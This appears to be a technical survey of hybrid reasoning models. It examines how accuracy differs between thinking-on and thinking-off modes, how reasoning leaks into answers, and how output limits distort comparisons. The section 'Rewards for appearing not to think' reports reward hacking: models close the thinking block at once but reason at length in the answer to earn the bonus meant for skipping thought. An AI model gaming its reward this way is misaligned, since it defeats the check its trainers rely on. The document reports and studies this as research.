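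Flash-0731 still has a thinking-off mode, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model again without changing its architecture, and did not disclose how the new training differed. The model's score on Artificial Analysis's index at maximum effort rose from 40 to 50. This doesn't show whether the gap between thinking on and off grew, because the new training may also have improved the thinking-off mode.

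V3.2 came between V3.1 and V4 and had both modes, so its scores could help show when the gap between thinking and non-thinking accuracy began to widen. *DeepSeek-V4* includes a chart of V3.2 and the V4 models on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench 2.0, but V3.1 has no pair of thinking and non-thinking scores on either test to compare with them. GPQA scores for V3.2 in both modes would show whether the gap had begun to widen before DeepSeek adopted on-policy distillation.

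V4.1-Flash followed in September 2026. AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a copy of the model's card, states that all results for the finished model use maximum effort. DeepSeek updated the model's weights on 17 October. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* reports a rise from 36.8 to 42.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, and Global Times reports a score of 77.0 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test. Neither source gives a score with thinking off.

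V4.1-Flash has a scale of effort from 1 to 100 in place of fixed levels. Developers using DeepSeek's own service choose between low, high and max, which correspond to 50, 75 and 100. As *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains, training subtracts a penalty from the reward for each reply:

penalty = min{C, k(b) · ℓ / L}, with k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b₀) / τ)

Here b is the requested effort, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length and C is the largest penalty allowed. The lowest effort used in training is b₀, and k₀ is the penalty rate at that effort. Each increase of τ in effort divides the penalty per token by about 2.7, so the model can think for longer with the same penalty. Training compares replies only with others at the same effort, which prevents long replies at high effort from making short ones at low effort look like failures.

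The published curves for this effort scale start at 25. Between 25 and 100, the average over eight reasoning and knowledge tests rose from 67.1 to 76.3, and the model used about two and a half times as many tokens. Much of that gain came from Apex, where the score rose from 25.3 to 65.6. On GPQA, the model scored 89.6 at an effort of 25 and gained only 1.3 points by 100. Its score at 25 was almost 15 points above V3.1's with thinking off, which is the highest thinking-off score in DeepSeek's tables for V3.1 and V4, so results at the low end of the scale are a poor guide to accuracy with thinking off.

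## How much reasoning remains when thinking is off

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* measures how much Qwen3-8B still reasons in its answers when thinking is off. It uses the length of the answers and a count of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which usually mark a point where a model checks or changes its reasoning. For comparison, the researchers also ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode.

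| Benchmark | Model and mode | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Self-correction words, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7 | 1,729 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, off | 24.0 | 4,062 | 184 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, on | 63.3 | 11,395 | 12,184 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.9 | 703 | 0 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, off | 82.9 | 958 | 646 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, on | 92.8 | 4,384 | 83,703 |
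| GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.2 | 775 | 0 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-8B, off | 47.9 | 1,365 | 616 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-8B, on | 59.1 | 7,451 | 66,152 |

On AIME, Qwen3-8B's answers with thinking off were more than a third as long as its answers with thinking on, and more than twice as long as the older model's. In one geometry problem with thinking off, it wrote "Wait — this is not correct" partway through its solution and then gave the wrong answer, 51. With thinking on, it gave the correct answer, 113.

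Self-correction is still much rarer with thinking off. Per token, the counted words are 20 to 28 times as common with thinking on, depending on the benchmark, so most of the visible working with thinking off probably consists of ordinary steps. The word counts also varied widely between evaluations. A second evaluation in the same study found only 24 such words on AIME with thinking off, although with thinking on it found nearly twice as many as the first evaluation. Length varied much less, at 4,677 tokens in the second evaluation.

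The researchers also used another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to classify the answers. It labeled 92 to 100% of the thinking-off answers from three Qwen3 models as containing reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), by several of the same researchers, reports a control in which the judge labeled none of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers as containing reasoning. But those answers averaged 1,729 tokens on AIME, far too many for a final result alone. The judge therefore seems to count exploration and second thoughts as reasoning, but not a plain worked solution.

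With thinking off, Qwen3-8B scored 17 to 23 points higher than the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Leaked reasoning can't explain the whole gap, because the two models were trained differently. The older model also scored about 75% on MATH-500 in the study's other runs, instead of 60%.

### Training factors that control the leakage

Thinking examples in the training data cause much of the extra length in answers given with thinking off. The researchers trained copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 80,000 mathematics examples each. The copy trained only on direct solutions averaged 430 tokens on MATH-500 and scored 53.1%. Another copy, trained on both direct solutions and thinking examples, averaged 2,971 tokens with thinking off and scored 77.4%. Turning thinking on raised that copy's score by only 8.7 points, to 86.1%.

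The researchers also varied four features of the training and judged success mainly by how short the thinking-off answers became. The table shows thinking-off results on MATH-500 after further training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last three rows show results from training on 80,000 examples.

| Change in training | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From 20,000 examples to 140,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1 → 63.9 |
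| From the same questions in both modes to different ones | 1,086 → 885 | 63.2 → 56.1 |
| From twice as many thinking examples as direct ones to half as many | 1,121 → 761 | 62.5 → 66.8 |
| From mixed training to two phases | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2 → 51.9 |

More data cut the length of the answers by about two thirds and slightly improved accuracy. Giving each mode its own questions also shortened the answers, but accuracy fell by 5.9 points at 20,000 examples, almost not at all at 40,000, and by 7.0 points at 80,000. The method changed the answer length of a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by less than 5%.

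Raising the ratio of direct to thinking examples from 2:1 to 4:1 did not shorten the answers further. At 4:1, AIME accuracy with thinking on was 20.6%, compared with 31.3% when thinking examples were in the majority. Part of that loss may come from having fewer thinking examples, since the total number of examples stayed the same.

Two-phase training starts with thinking examples alone and then mixes in direct ones, an approach similar to the one Qwen3's developers used. It produced the shortest answers in the table and the largest loss of accuracy, although the loss nearly vanished at 140,000 examples. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that in mixed training the long thinking examples dominate what the model learns and interfere with the direct style.

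### What the shorter answers cost

The study recommends two-phase training on 140,000 examples. The researchers compared this recipe with mixed training on 80,000 examples and concluded that it maintains accuracy with thinking on and off. Their results support this conclusion on MATH-500 but not on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics.

| Test | Training | Accuracy, off | Tokens, off | Self-correction words, off | Accuracy, on | Gap |
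|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Mixed | 63.2 | 1,086 | 5,917 | 85.9 | 22.7 |
| MATH-500 | Recipe | 63.6 | 586 | 522 | 86.8 | 23.2 |
| MMLU-STEM | Mixed | 81.0 | 2,014 | 24,653 | 84.7 | 3.7 |
| MMLU-STEM | Recipe | 60.6 | 957 | 4,017 | 84.7 | 24.1 |

On MATH-500, the recipe nearly halved the length of thinking-off answers and removed 91% of the self-correction words without reducing accuracy. More data explains much of the drop in length. Mixed training on 140,000 examples had already cut the average answer by about 310 tokens, to 776, out of a total reduction of 500 tokens.

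On MMLU-STEM, thinking-off accuracy fell by 20.4 points while thinking-on accuracy stayed the same, so the gap grew from 3.7 points to 24.1. The first model wrote about 2,000 tokens per answer with thinking off, so its small gap doesn't show that it hardly needed to reason on these questions.

Results on GPQA are similar. After mixed training on 20,000 examples, the accuracy gap between thinking on and off was 0.5 points, and thinking-off answers averaged 5,503 tokens. After two-phase training on the same amount of data, the gap was 14.4 points, and thinking-off answers averaged 1,404 tokens.

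Short answers can be more accurate than this. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without this extra training, scored 75.4% on MATH-500 in 641 tokens, about 12 points more than either hybrid with thinking off. Some of the hybrids' accuracy gap between thinking on and off may therefore come from training that weakened their direct answers.

### The balance between the two modes

In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with seven ratios of thinking to direct examples and three schedules: thinking examples first, direct examples first, or the two interleaved. They kept the number of thinking examples at 1,500 and varied the number of direct examples from 375 to 6,000, so a shortage of thinking examples could not explain any harm to the thinking mode. Their benchmark, Fusion Bench, tests the thinking mode on olympiad-level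 problems and the thinking-off mode on grade-school word problems, so it can't be used to compare the two modes on the same questions.

Increasing the number of direct examples from the lowest setting to the highest shortened thinking-off answers by 28%. It also lowered thinking-on accuracy from 22.4% to 19.9%, averaged over the three schedules. Across all settings, accuracy in the two modes had a correlation of −0.58, so settings that did better in one mode tended to do worse in the other. Each test had only 375 questions, so chance could account for some of these small differences.

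The best order for the training examples appears to depend on the mix of data. With equal amounts of thinking and direct examples, putting the thinking examples first gave a thinking-off accuracy of 64.0%, below the untuned model's 68.3%, while interleaving gave 71.7%. With four times as many direct examples as thinking ones, putting the thinking examples first did better than interleaving, at 73.7% against 70.3%. The thinking-first schedule, which resembles two-phase training, also gave the shortest thinking-off answers on average.

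### Rewards for appearing not to think

Some researchers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to decide when to think, and give it a larger reward for a right answer if it skips thinking. The training software often checks only whether the response starts by closing the thinking block. A model can therefore close the block immediately, reason at length in its answer and still earn the larger reward.

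Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, found an extreme case in AutoThink, a method for training models to choose whether to think. After the first stage of training, a small AutoThink model's responses on AIME 2024 averaged 10,845 tokens when they counted as not thinking, only about 9% fewer than the 11,976 when they counted as thinking. The model chose its mode for each response, so the two averages may cover different questions. In one example, an AutoThink model closed the thinking block, worked through the problem with remarks such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", closed the block a second time and gave the correct answer.

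AdaptThink, another method, sets one length limit for all responses without thinking. But a limit long enough for a contest problem leaves plenty of room to reason about an easy one. Gan and colleagues instead set the limit for each question at twice the average length of the solutions that the model writes after its thinking block when it thinks. If those solutions average 400 tokens, a response without thinking may use up to 800.

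A right answer without thinking earns 2 points if it stays within the limit, while a right answer with thinking earns 1. A wrong answer without thinking loses 1 point, and any response over the limit loses 2. Across five mathematics tests, responses without thinking averaged 837 tokens under this method and 5,876 under AutoThink's first stage. But on AIME 2024 the model skipped thinking in only 1.7% of its responses, so the method mostly taught it to think openly on hard problems.

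### Gains from training with thinking off

Reasoning can also move into the answer when training gives no bonus for skipping the thinking block. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with thinking off and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. On average, its answers grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and the number of self-correction words in each rose from 1.3 to 13. The original model scored 74% with thinking on, so training narrowed the gap to that score from 57 points to 31.

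The researchers tested whether the model had learned new skills or was reusing its thinking mode. They compared its activations, the numbers it computes internally, on the same text with thinking on and off, and found eight directions that capture much of the difference. They then reset the trained model's activations along those directions to the original model's values while it answered the problems. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%, close to the original model's 18.9% in the same experiment.

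Resetting those directions removed 75% of the gain and shortened the answers from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Resetting eight random directions had almost no effect, so the loss was not just damage from interfering with the model. Each score is based on only 180 answers, so 75% is a rough estimate.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest why rewarding correct answers has this effect. When the model answered the same question several times, its correct answers tended to resemble its thinking-mode output slightly more than its wrong answers did, so training that rewards correct answers also rewards text that resembles thinking.

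Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, covered more cases, with three hybrid models, three training methods and 16 answers to each of 120 contest problems. They calculated the share of each gain that depended on a shift towards the thinking mode as

λ = (T − R) / (T − B)

B is the original model's accuracy with thinking off, and T is the trained model's. R is the trained model's accuracy after the researchers cancel the shift in its activations. If training raises accuracy from 30% (B) to 50% (T), and cancelling the shift lowers it to 40% (R), then λ is 0.5.

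In the nine trained versions that improved and shifted towards thinking, λ ranged from 0.42 to 0.79. The researchers also pushed the original models' activations towards the thinking mode without training them. They tried five strengths, from half to twice the average difference between the modes, and the best strength for each model reproduced 92 to 110% of its best trained version's gain. They estimate that adding only as much shift as training produced would change accuracy by about as much as cancelling that shift did. They caution that the single direction they used may miss some of the leaked reasoning, so the rest of a gain is not necessarily a new ability to answer directly. Both studies cover only contest mathematics and models of 8 billion weights or fewer.

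### Long answers from models without a thinking mode

In *Disable "Thinking," Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, Marie (2026) tested several recent "instruct" models, which developers market as giving direct answers. On AIME problems, many of them wrote thousands of tokens of hesitation, self-questioning and partial attempts before answering. One was the 4B version of Qwen3's Instruct-2507, which scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the first Qwen3 release did with thinking off. The 4B model's long output makes it more likely that longer visible reasoning also contributed to the 235B model's 45.6-point rise.

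Even models of similar size varied widely in how much they wrote. Marie therefore argues that comparing their accuracy without their token counts is misleading.

Newer hybrids can write long answers with thinking off too. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B averaged 1,664 tokens on MATH-500 with thinking off and 8,003 reasoning tokens with it on. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 958 and 4,384. Both models' counts were nearly five times as high with thinking on. Qwen3.5-27B is more than three times as large as Qwen3-8B, so its longer answers may not be due to the newer release.

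### What the published gap leaves out

A published gap compares long reasoning in the thinking block with shorter working in the answer. If S is accuracy in a given condition, the full loss from allowing no written steps has two parts:

S(on) − S(answer-only) = [S(on) − S(off)] + [S(off) − S(answer-only)]

Developers publish the gap in accuracy between thinking on and thinking off. That gap leaves out the value of the working a model still writes in its visible answer when thinking is off, which came to 51 points on open-ended mathematics in the tests by Lei and colleagues. When visible working helps, the published gap therefore understates how much the model depends on written reasoning. On a task where writing out steps lowers accuracy, the value of visible working would be negative, and the published gap would overstate the dependence.

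A model can write out its working in either mode, so the published accuracy gap is the right figure for choosing between modes but not for judging what the model can do without writing any steps.

When reasoning moves from the thinking block into the answer, the accuracy gap between thinking on and off shrinks, and the visible working in the answer adds more to accuracy. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the gap fell by 26 points. If the model's answer-only accuracy had stayed the same, the gain from its visible working would have risen by 26 points, and its total dependence on written reasoning would not have changed.

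The accuracy gap between the two modes can narrow because a model writes out more of its reasoning in the answer when thinking is off. Readers can rule this out only if a table reports the average number of tokens per answer in each mode, for each benchmark and from the same runs as the scores. With thinking on, the table should count the thinking block and the answer separately. If a new release has a smaller gap but its thinking-off answers have not become longer, extra visible reasoning is unlikely to be the cause. If those answers have tripled in length, the reasoning may have moved into them. The comparison works best within one line of models, because different developers' models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

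## The gap when output length is limited

Published comparisons usually allow both modes enough tokens to finish nearly every answer. Thinking mode uses far more tokens, over four times as many for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. Generating tokens takes time and costs money, so many services limit the total number used for thinking and the answer. Under a tight limit, a model can be less accurate with thinking on than off, because it may run out of tokens before it answers.

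### School mathematics under a shared limit

*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school word problems, with the same output limit whether thinking was on or off. When a reply contained no marked answer, the paper's software used the last number in the text as the answer, which mostly helped the thinking mode.

| Output limit | Off | On | Tokens used, off | Tokens used, on | Thinking replies that finished |
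|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.8 | 3.0 | 113 | 128 | 0% |
| 256 | 87.5 | 18.0 | 146 | 255 | 1.4% |
| 512 | 93.1 | 56.9 | 152 | 460 | 37.4% |
| 2,048 | about 93 | 93.1 | 153 | 744 | 92.8% |

On GSM8K with a 256-token limit, the model's accuracy is 69.5 points lower with thinking on than with it off, and 98.6% of the thinking replies hit the limit. With a 2,048-token limit, the two modes are equally accurate, but thinking uses nearly five times as many tokens. GSM8K is easy enough for this model that thinking doesn't visibly improve accuracy even when it has room to finish.

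Nie and colleagues split the thinking-on score into two parts:

accuracy = F · a + (1 − F) · c

F is the share of replies that finish within the limit, a is the accuracy of those replies, and c is the accuracy of those cut off. At 512 tokens, F is 0.374, a is 99.0% and c is 31.8%, so overall accuracy is 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8, or 56.9%. Nearly all the errors are in the unfinished replies.

The 99.0% figure somewhat overstates how well the thinking mode performs, because the model finishes sooner on easy questions. But at 2,048 tokens, 92.8% of replies finished and accuracy rose to 93.1%, which shows that the model could also answer most of the other questions. The negative gaps at shorter limits therefore mostly reflect cut-off answers, and are weak evidence of how well the model reasons when it has enough tokens.

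The formula also gives a rough estimate of the output limit at which the model scores the same with thinking on and off. If cut-off replies score zero, F · a must equal the thinking-off score, so F must be about 93.1 / 99.0, or 94%. Instead of testing every limit, a tester can run a small sample with thinking on and find the length within which 94% of replies finish.

### Newer models run out of room sooner

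The loss at 512 tokens is about twice as large for Qwen3.5-27B as for Qwen3-8B. Nie and colleagues attribute this to model size, but their results for other models suggest a different cause.

| Model, 512-token limit | Off | On | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1 | 56.9 | −36.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (120 problems) | 98.3 | 60.0 | −38.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.2 | 15.5 | −77.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5 | 18.4 | −77.1 |

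The gap differs much more between generations than between model sizes. The two Qwen3 models have nearly the same gap although one is four times the size of the other, as do the two Qwen3.5 models, which differ threefold in size. The median length of a thinking reply on GSM8K is about 540 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 993 for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-27B finished only 0.7% of its replies within 512 tokens.

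Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.0% with thinking off and 87.5% with it on, in a test on 200 of these school problems. The sample is small, but the unpaired standard error of the gap is only about 2.5 points. With thinking on, the model finished 147 replies and got 144 of them right, or 98.0%, the same as its score with thinking off. It got 31 of the 53 unfinished ones right, so the whole 10.5-point loss comes from replies that ran out of tokens.

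### Harder questions need a higher limit

Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 and on five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning questions. The five tasks contain 1,187 questions on topics such as dates, logical deduction and tracking objects as people swap them.

| Output limit | MATH-500, off | MATH-500, on | BIG-Bench Hard, off | BIG-Bench Hard, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
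| 512 | 40.6 | 6.2 | 66.4 | 45.8 |
| 1,024 | 59.8 | 18.0 | 75.1 | 73.6 |
| 2,048 | 68.4 | 54.8 | 75.1 | 86.0 |
| 4,096 | 68.6 | 71.0 | not tested | not tested |

On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy becomes higher with thinking on than off somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and the difference is about 11 points at the higher limit. The gap varies widely between tasks. At 256 tokens, the model tracked swapped objects correctly 88.8% of the time with thinking off and 0.8% with it on. At 2,048 tokens, its accuracy on that task was 94.8% with thinking off and 99.2% with it on.

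On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scores higher with thinking off at a limit of 2,048 tokens and higher with thinking on at 4,096, though the 2.4-point gap at 4,096 is smaller than its standard error. In the Qwen team's own tests, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, thinking raised the score by 10.0 points. Depending on the limit, a tester could therefore report that thinking lowers the model's MATH-500 score by 14 points or raises it by 10.

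The exact MATH-500 scores are uncertain. The runs at the two lower limits used different processors from the rest, and a 2,048-token run on those processors gave 64.4 with thinking off and 44.0 with it on. The thinking-off scores also level off at 68.6, well below the 82.9 in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, even though the average answer used only 684 tokens. Something other than the limit, perhaps the grading or the lack of random sampling, lowered them.

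### What an unfinished thought is worth

An output limit can lower accuracy by leaving no room for an answer or by stopping the reasoning before it becomes useful. Nie and colleagues tried to separate these effects by passing the unfinished reasoning to the same model with thinking off and asking it to answer.

On GSM8K, the model scored 67.6% when it had 256 tokens to think and then up to 256 more to answer in thinking-off mode, compared with 18.0% when thinking and answer shared 256 tokens. Separate room for the answer thus recovered about 50 points. But in the same experiment, the model scored 87.0% with no thinking and half the tokens. A missing answer cannot explain the remaining 19.4-point gap, so a short, unfinished thought itself seems to do some harm, perhaps by committing the model to a slow approach.

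The researchers draw a stronger conclusion from another test that reserved the last 256 of 512 tokens for the answer. Accuracy was 56.0%, no better than without the reserve, which they take to mean that lost answers are not the problem. However, the average length and the share of replies that hit the limit were also identical to those in the ordinary 512-token run. Stopping the thinking at 256 tokens every time should have changed both, so the reserve may never have taken effect.

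Longer unfinished thoughts are much more useful. On 64 MATH-500 questions that Qwen3-8B had not finished after 4,096 tokens of thinking, the cut-off text yielded the right answer 37.5% of the time. When the model answered with thinking off after reading the same text, it was right 68.8% of the time. Qwen3's thinking budget also relies on the model's ability to answer from unfinished thinking, so a 512-token budget restricts the model much less than a 512-token output limit.

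### A cap on thinking in a team game

A cap can also limit the quality of decisions when the model still has room to act. *SANZARU* (Li, An and Du, 2026) tested this with a game in which three copies of a model defuse a bomb together. One agent sees the bomb but cannot hear, another holds the manual but can communicate only through hand symbols, and the third can cut wires but cannot see. The symbols initially have no agreed meaning, so the team has to invent a code. The game ends if the team takes a wrong action or runs out of rounds, and each puzzle allows between 8 and 24 rounds.

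Qwen-3.8-Flash played the same 216 games under three conditions.

| Thinking | Games won | Ran out of rounds | Wrong action | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 44 | 75 | 97 | 20.4% |
| Capped at 4,096 tokens | 66 | 41 | 109 | 30.6% |
| Uncapped | 129 | 60 | 27 | 59.7% |

Capped thinking mainly got teams to act. With thinking off, 71 of the 75 teams that ran out of rounds never tried to do anything to the bomb, and with capped thinking that number fell to 36. Wrong actions rose by 12, which could be chance, or could mean that some teams that would otherwise have waited cut the wrong wire.

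Removing the cap cut wrong actions from 109 to 27, while the number of teams that ran out of rounds rose from 41 to 60. The benefit was greatest on the puzzles that combine several difficulties, where the success rate was 8.3% with thinking off, 12.5% with capped thinking and 50.0% with uncapped thinking. Many of those puzzles require several correct actions as the bomb changes, so one poor decision can lose the game.

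If Li and colleagues had tested only the capped mode, they would have found a gap of 10 points instead of 39. On GSM8K, a limit lowered accuracy mostly by cutting responses off before they gave an answer. In Li and colleagues' study, the capped teams acted more often than the teams with thinking off, but they lacked enough reasoning to act correctly.

Two details make the 39-point gap harder to compare with other gaps. Even with thinking off, the agents wrote private notes in ordinary text before each move, so they always did some visible reasoning. Li and colleagues also capped each response at 8,000 tokens in the main runs, and they do not say whether they lifted that limit for uncapped thinking. If they kept it, a higher limit might have produced a larger gap.

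The choice of mode also affects the study's ranking of seven models. To save money, the researchers turned thinking off for three of them. One of these, Qwen-3.8-Flash, came last, but its uncapped score would have put it third.

### One thought cut at six lengths

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) eliminated the problem of missing answers in *S1Arena-MM*, a benchmark of 51,060 questions about images, video and audio. Each question, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross the road, has a fixed set of options. For the 13 models with a thinking mode, they generated one thought of up to 2,048 tokens per question. They cut that thought after 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, closed the thinking block each time, and read the probability the model gave to each option as the next token.

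Every cut produces an answer, and cuts of the same reasoning trace differ only in length, whereas separate runs at each budget would also differ by chance. However, the model is not told its budget, so it cannot plan a shorter line of reasoning. People who set a budget for a model that can adapt to it may see better results.

Thinking briefly could make a model less accurate than not thinking at all. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines many tokens at once instead of writing them in order, was more than 13 points less accurate after 128 tokens of thinking than with thinking off, for both images and video. It always gave an answer, so this supports the finding on GSM8K that an unfinished thought can itself lower accuracy.

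With the full 2,048 tokens, thinking improved accuracy for all 13 models on images and for 12 on video. The table shows five of these models, with the gap in brackets. GameWorld and BALROG are sets of computer games that the model plays from screenshots, scored by progress through the game.

| Model | Images | Video | GameWorld | BALROG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.8 → 70.6 (5.8) | 62.5 → 67.0 (4.5) | 34.6 → 49.3 (14.7) | 8.1 → 28.0 (19.9) |
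| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.7 → 66.9 (6.2) | 63.9 → 66.0 (2.1) | 29.5 → 40.8 (11.3) | 3.7 → 9.5 (5.8) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.8 → 48.0 (9.2) | 47.9 → 52.0 (4.1) | 18.5 → 31.2 (12.7) | 0.0 → 4.5 (4.5) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.5 → 68.4 (3.9) | 56.8 → 60.8 (4.0) | 32.5 → 41.5 (9.0) | 9.7 → 8.5 (−1.2) |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 59.3 → 60.3 (1.0) | 60.0 → 58.3 (−1.7) | 21.6 → 29.3 (7.7) | 2.4 → 9.4 (7.0) |

These gaps are relative to an answer-only baseline, because the model can't write any visible working before it chooses. The gaps on images and video are still modest, which suggests that most of these decisions need little written reasoning.

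The 2,048-token cap on thinking probably lowers some of the thinking-on scores. Up to 39% of a model's thoughts on video reached the cap, as did up to 92% of its thoughts in the games. The gaps in the games therefore mostly show the benefit of unfinished thinking, and a higher cap might widen them.

Thinking also made most models' probabilities less reliable. Lin and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the correct answer (lower is better). For Qwen3.8-27B on images, the score rose from 0.439 to 0.528 even though accuracy improved. When a model settles on one option while thinking, it probably then gives that option nearly all the probability, so it is more confident when it is wrong.

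### An emptied block and the official off mode

Cutting the thinking at 0 tokens leaves the thinking-on prompt followed by an empty thinking block. For the Qwen3.5 models, this is the same prompt that the official off switch produces. It differs for Qwen3.8-27B, whose thinking-on prompt has an extra line that sets the reasoning effort, and for Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, whose thinking-on prompts contain a flag that turns thinking on.

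With an emptied block, these models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video than in their official off mode, although they wrote no thinking in either case. This is probably because the prompt calls for thinking but then contains an empty thinking block, a combination that may have been rare in training.

With the official switch, Qwen3.8-27B has a gap of 5.8 points on images. Using the emptied block as the baseline would raise the gap to at least 7.8 points, even though the model and its thinking would not change. Testers can easily make this error with any model whose template changes more than the thinking markers, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They can avoid it by using the developer's own switch and publishing the resulting prompt.

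Some models can only be tested with thinking off by giving them an empty thinking block. Lin and colleagues did this with Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Thinking, which thinks by default. The unfamiliar prompt may therefore account for part of its 5.1-point gap on images.

### Models that never stop thinking

Some small models have no off mode, and others have one but seldom finish their reasoning on hard tasks when thinking is on. The tester's rule for stopping the output strongly affects the scores of both groups.

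DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always thinks. Nie and colleagues capped its output and gave it a short extra pass to state an answer if it reached the limit without one. On MATH-500 with a 1,024-token limit, it needed the extra pass on 65.0% of questions and scored 28.4%. With 4,096 tokens, it needed the extra pass on 22.4% and scored 49.0%. Neither score measures the model's accuracy without thinking.

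*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the text-only benchmark that S1Arena-MM builds on, included five models whose thinking could not be turned off, from the small gpt-oss-20b to Claude Opus 5.5, and ran each at its lowest reasoning effort. This setting leaves the answer intact, but accuracy there, as at the low end of DeepSeek's effort scale, is a poor guide to accuracy with thinking off.

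Small hybrid models can also keep thinking until they reach the token limit. Qwen3.5-2B averaged 1,973 tokens per decision in the games of S1Arena-MM, just below the cap of 2,048. The model could still play because Lin and colleagues closed the unfinished thinking block and read off a choice. In the *Turkish MMLU Pro* pilot, small models that reached the limit had no answer. The same model with the same cap could therefore get very different scores depending on whether testers let it answer from unfinished thinking.

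### Which comparison answers which question

Under the same output limit, the thinking-off mode usually uses fewer tokens because it stops early. Someone with a fixed token budget could use the remaining tokens for more attempts. On MATH-500, Nie and colleagues drew five thinking-off answers per question from Qwen3-8B and took the most common one. This scored 76.6% and used 2,685 tokens per question, while a single thinking-on attempt with a 4,096-token limit scored 71.0% and used 2,567. The thinking-on mode might have scored above 76.6% with a higher limit, but it would also have used more tokens.

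The right comparison depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | Comparison to use |
|---|---|
| How much can thinking add when length does not matter? | Both modes, with a limit high enough for nearly every reply to finish |
| Which mode suits a service with a fixed output limit? | Both modes at that limit, with a missing answer counted as wrong |
| How much thinking is worth paying for? | Several thinking budgets, with the block closed and room left for the answer |
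| What is the best use of a given number of tokens? | Thinking on against several thinking-off attempts that use the same total |
| How accurate is the model without any thinking? | The official off mode, not an emptied block or the lowest effort |

The most useful extra number a tester can publish is the share of thinking replies that reached the limit. The accuracy gap reflects what thinking adds if that share is close to zero, but if it is large, the gap depends on the limit and on how the software handles unfinished reasoning.

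## Which kinds of task lose most

Turning thinking off lowers accuracy most on contest mathematics and hardly at all on following simple instructions. The table combines the gaps, in points, from the Claude, Qwen3 and DeepSeek comparisons. The Claude column uses four models from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7, the Qwen3 column uses the 4B, 32B and 235B models, and the DeepSeek column uses V3.1 and V4-Pro at Max. A dash means no model in the column has a score in both modes.

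| Kind of task | Tests | Claude | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | AIME, HMMT | 38 | 47 to 57 | 27 to 64 |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | – | 33 to 35 | 18 to 37 |
| Hard science questions | GPQA Diamond | 3 to 5 | 8 to 14 | 5 to 17 |
| Software-agent work | SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench | −3 | – | 7 to 9 |
| Broad knowledge | MMLU-Redux, MMLU-Pro | – | 4 to 6 | 1 to 5 |
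| Instruction following | IFEval, IFBench | 2 to 15 | 0 to 2 | – |

V4-Pro gives the clearest ranking because it is the only model with scores in both modes for five of the six kinds of task. In log-odds, which allow for ceiling effects, the gaps between its thinking and non-thinking scores in *DeepSeek-V4* are 3.75 on HMMT, 2.39 on LiveCodeBench, 1.22 on GPQA Diamond, and about 0.4 on MMLU-Pro and each of the two software-agent tests. The top three therefore keep their order on this measure, while agent work and broad knowledge are roughly equal.

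The order of the other tasks is less certain. The gap on science questions varies a lot between models, and a 15-point gap on IFBench would put instruction following above science for Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmarks also differ in subject, difficulty, answer format and length. Several studies that turned thinking on and off for other kinds of task show more clearly where it helps and where it does harm.

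### Judging which answer is better

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, where the judge sees two answers to a request and picks the better one. Both modes used the same prompt, and each pair appeared in both orders. The table shows how often the two modes agreed.

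| Category | Both right | Only thinking on right | Only thinking off right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.4% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Difficult chat | 56.3% | 22.5% | 4.0% | 17.3% |
| Safety | 81.5% | 6.2% | 2.7% | 9.6% |
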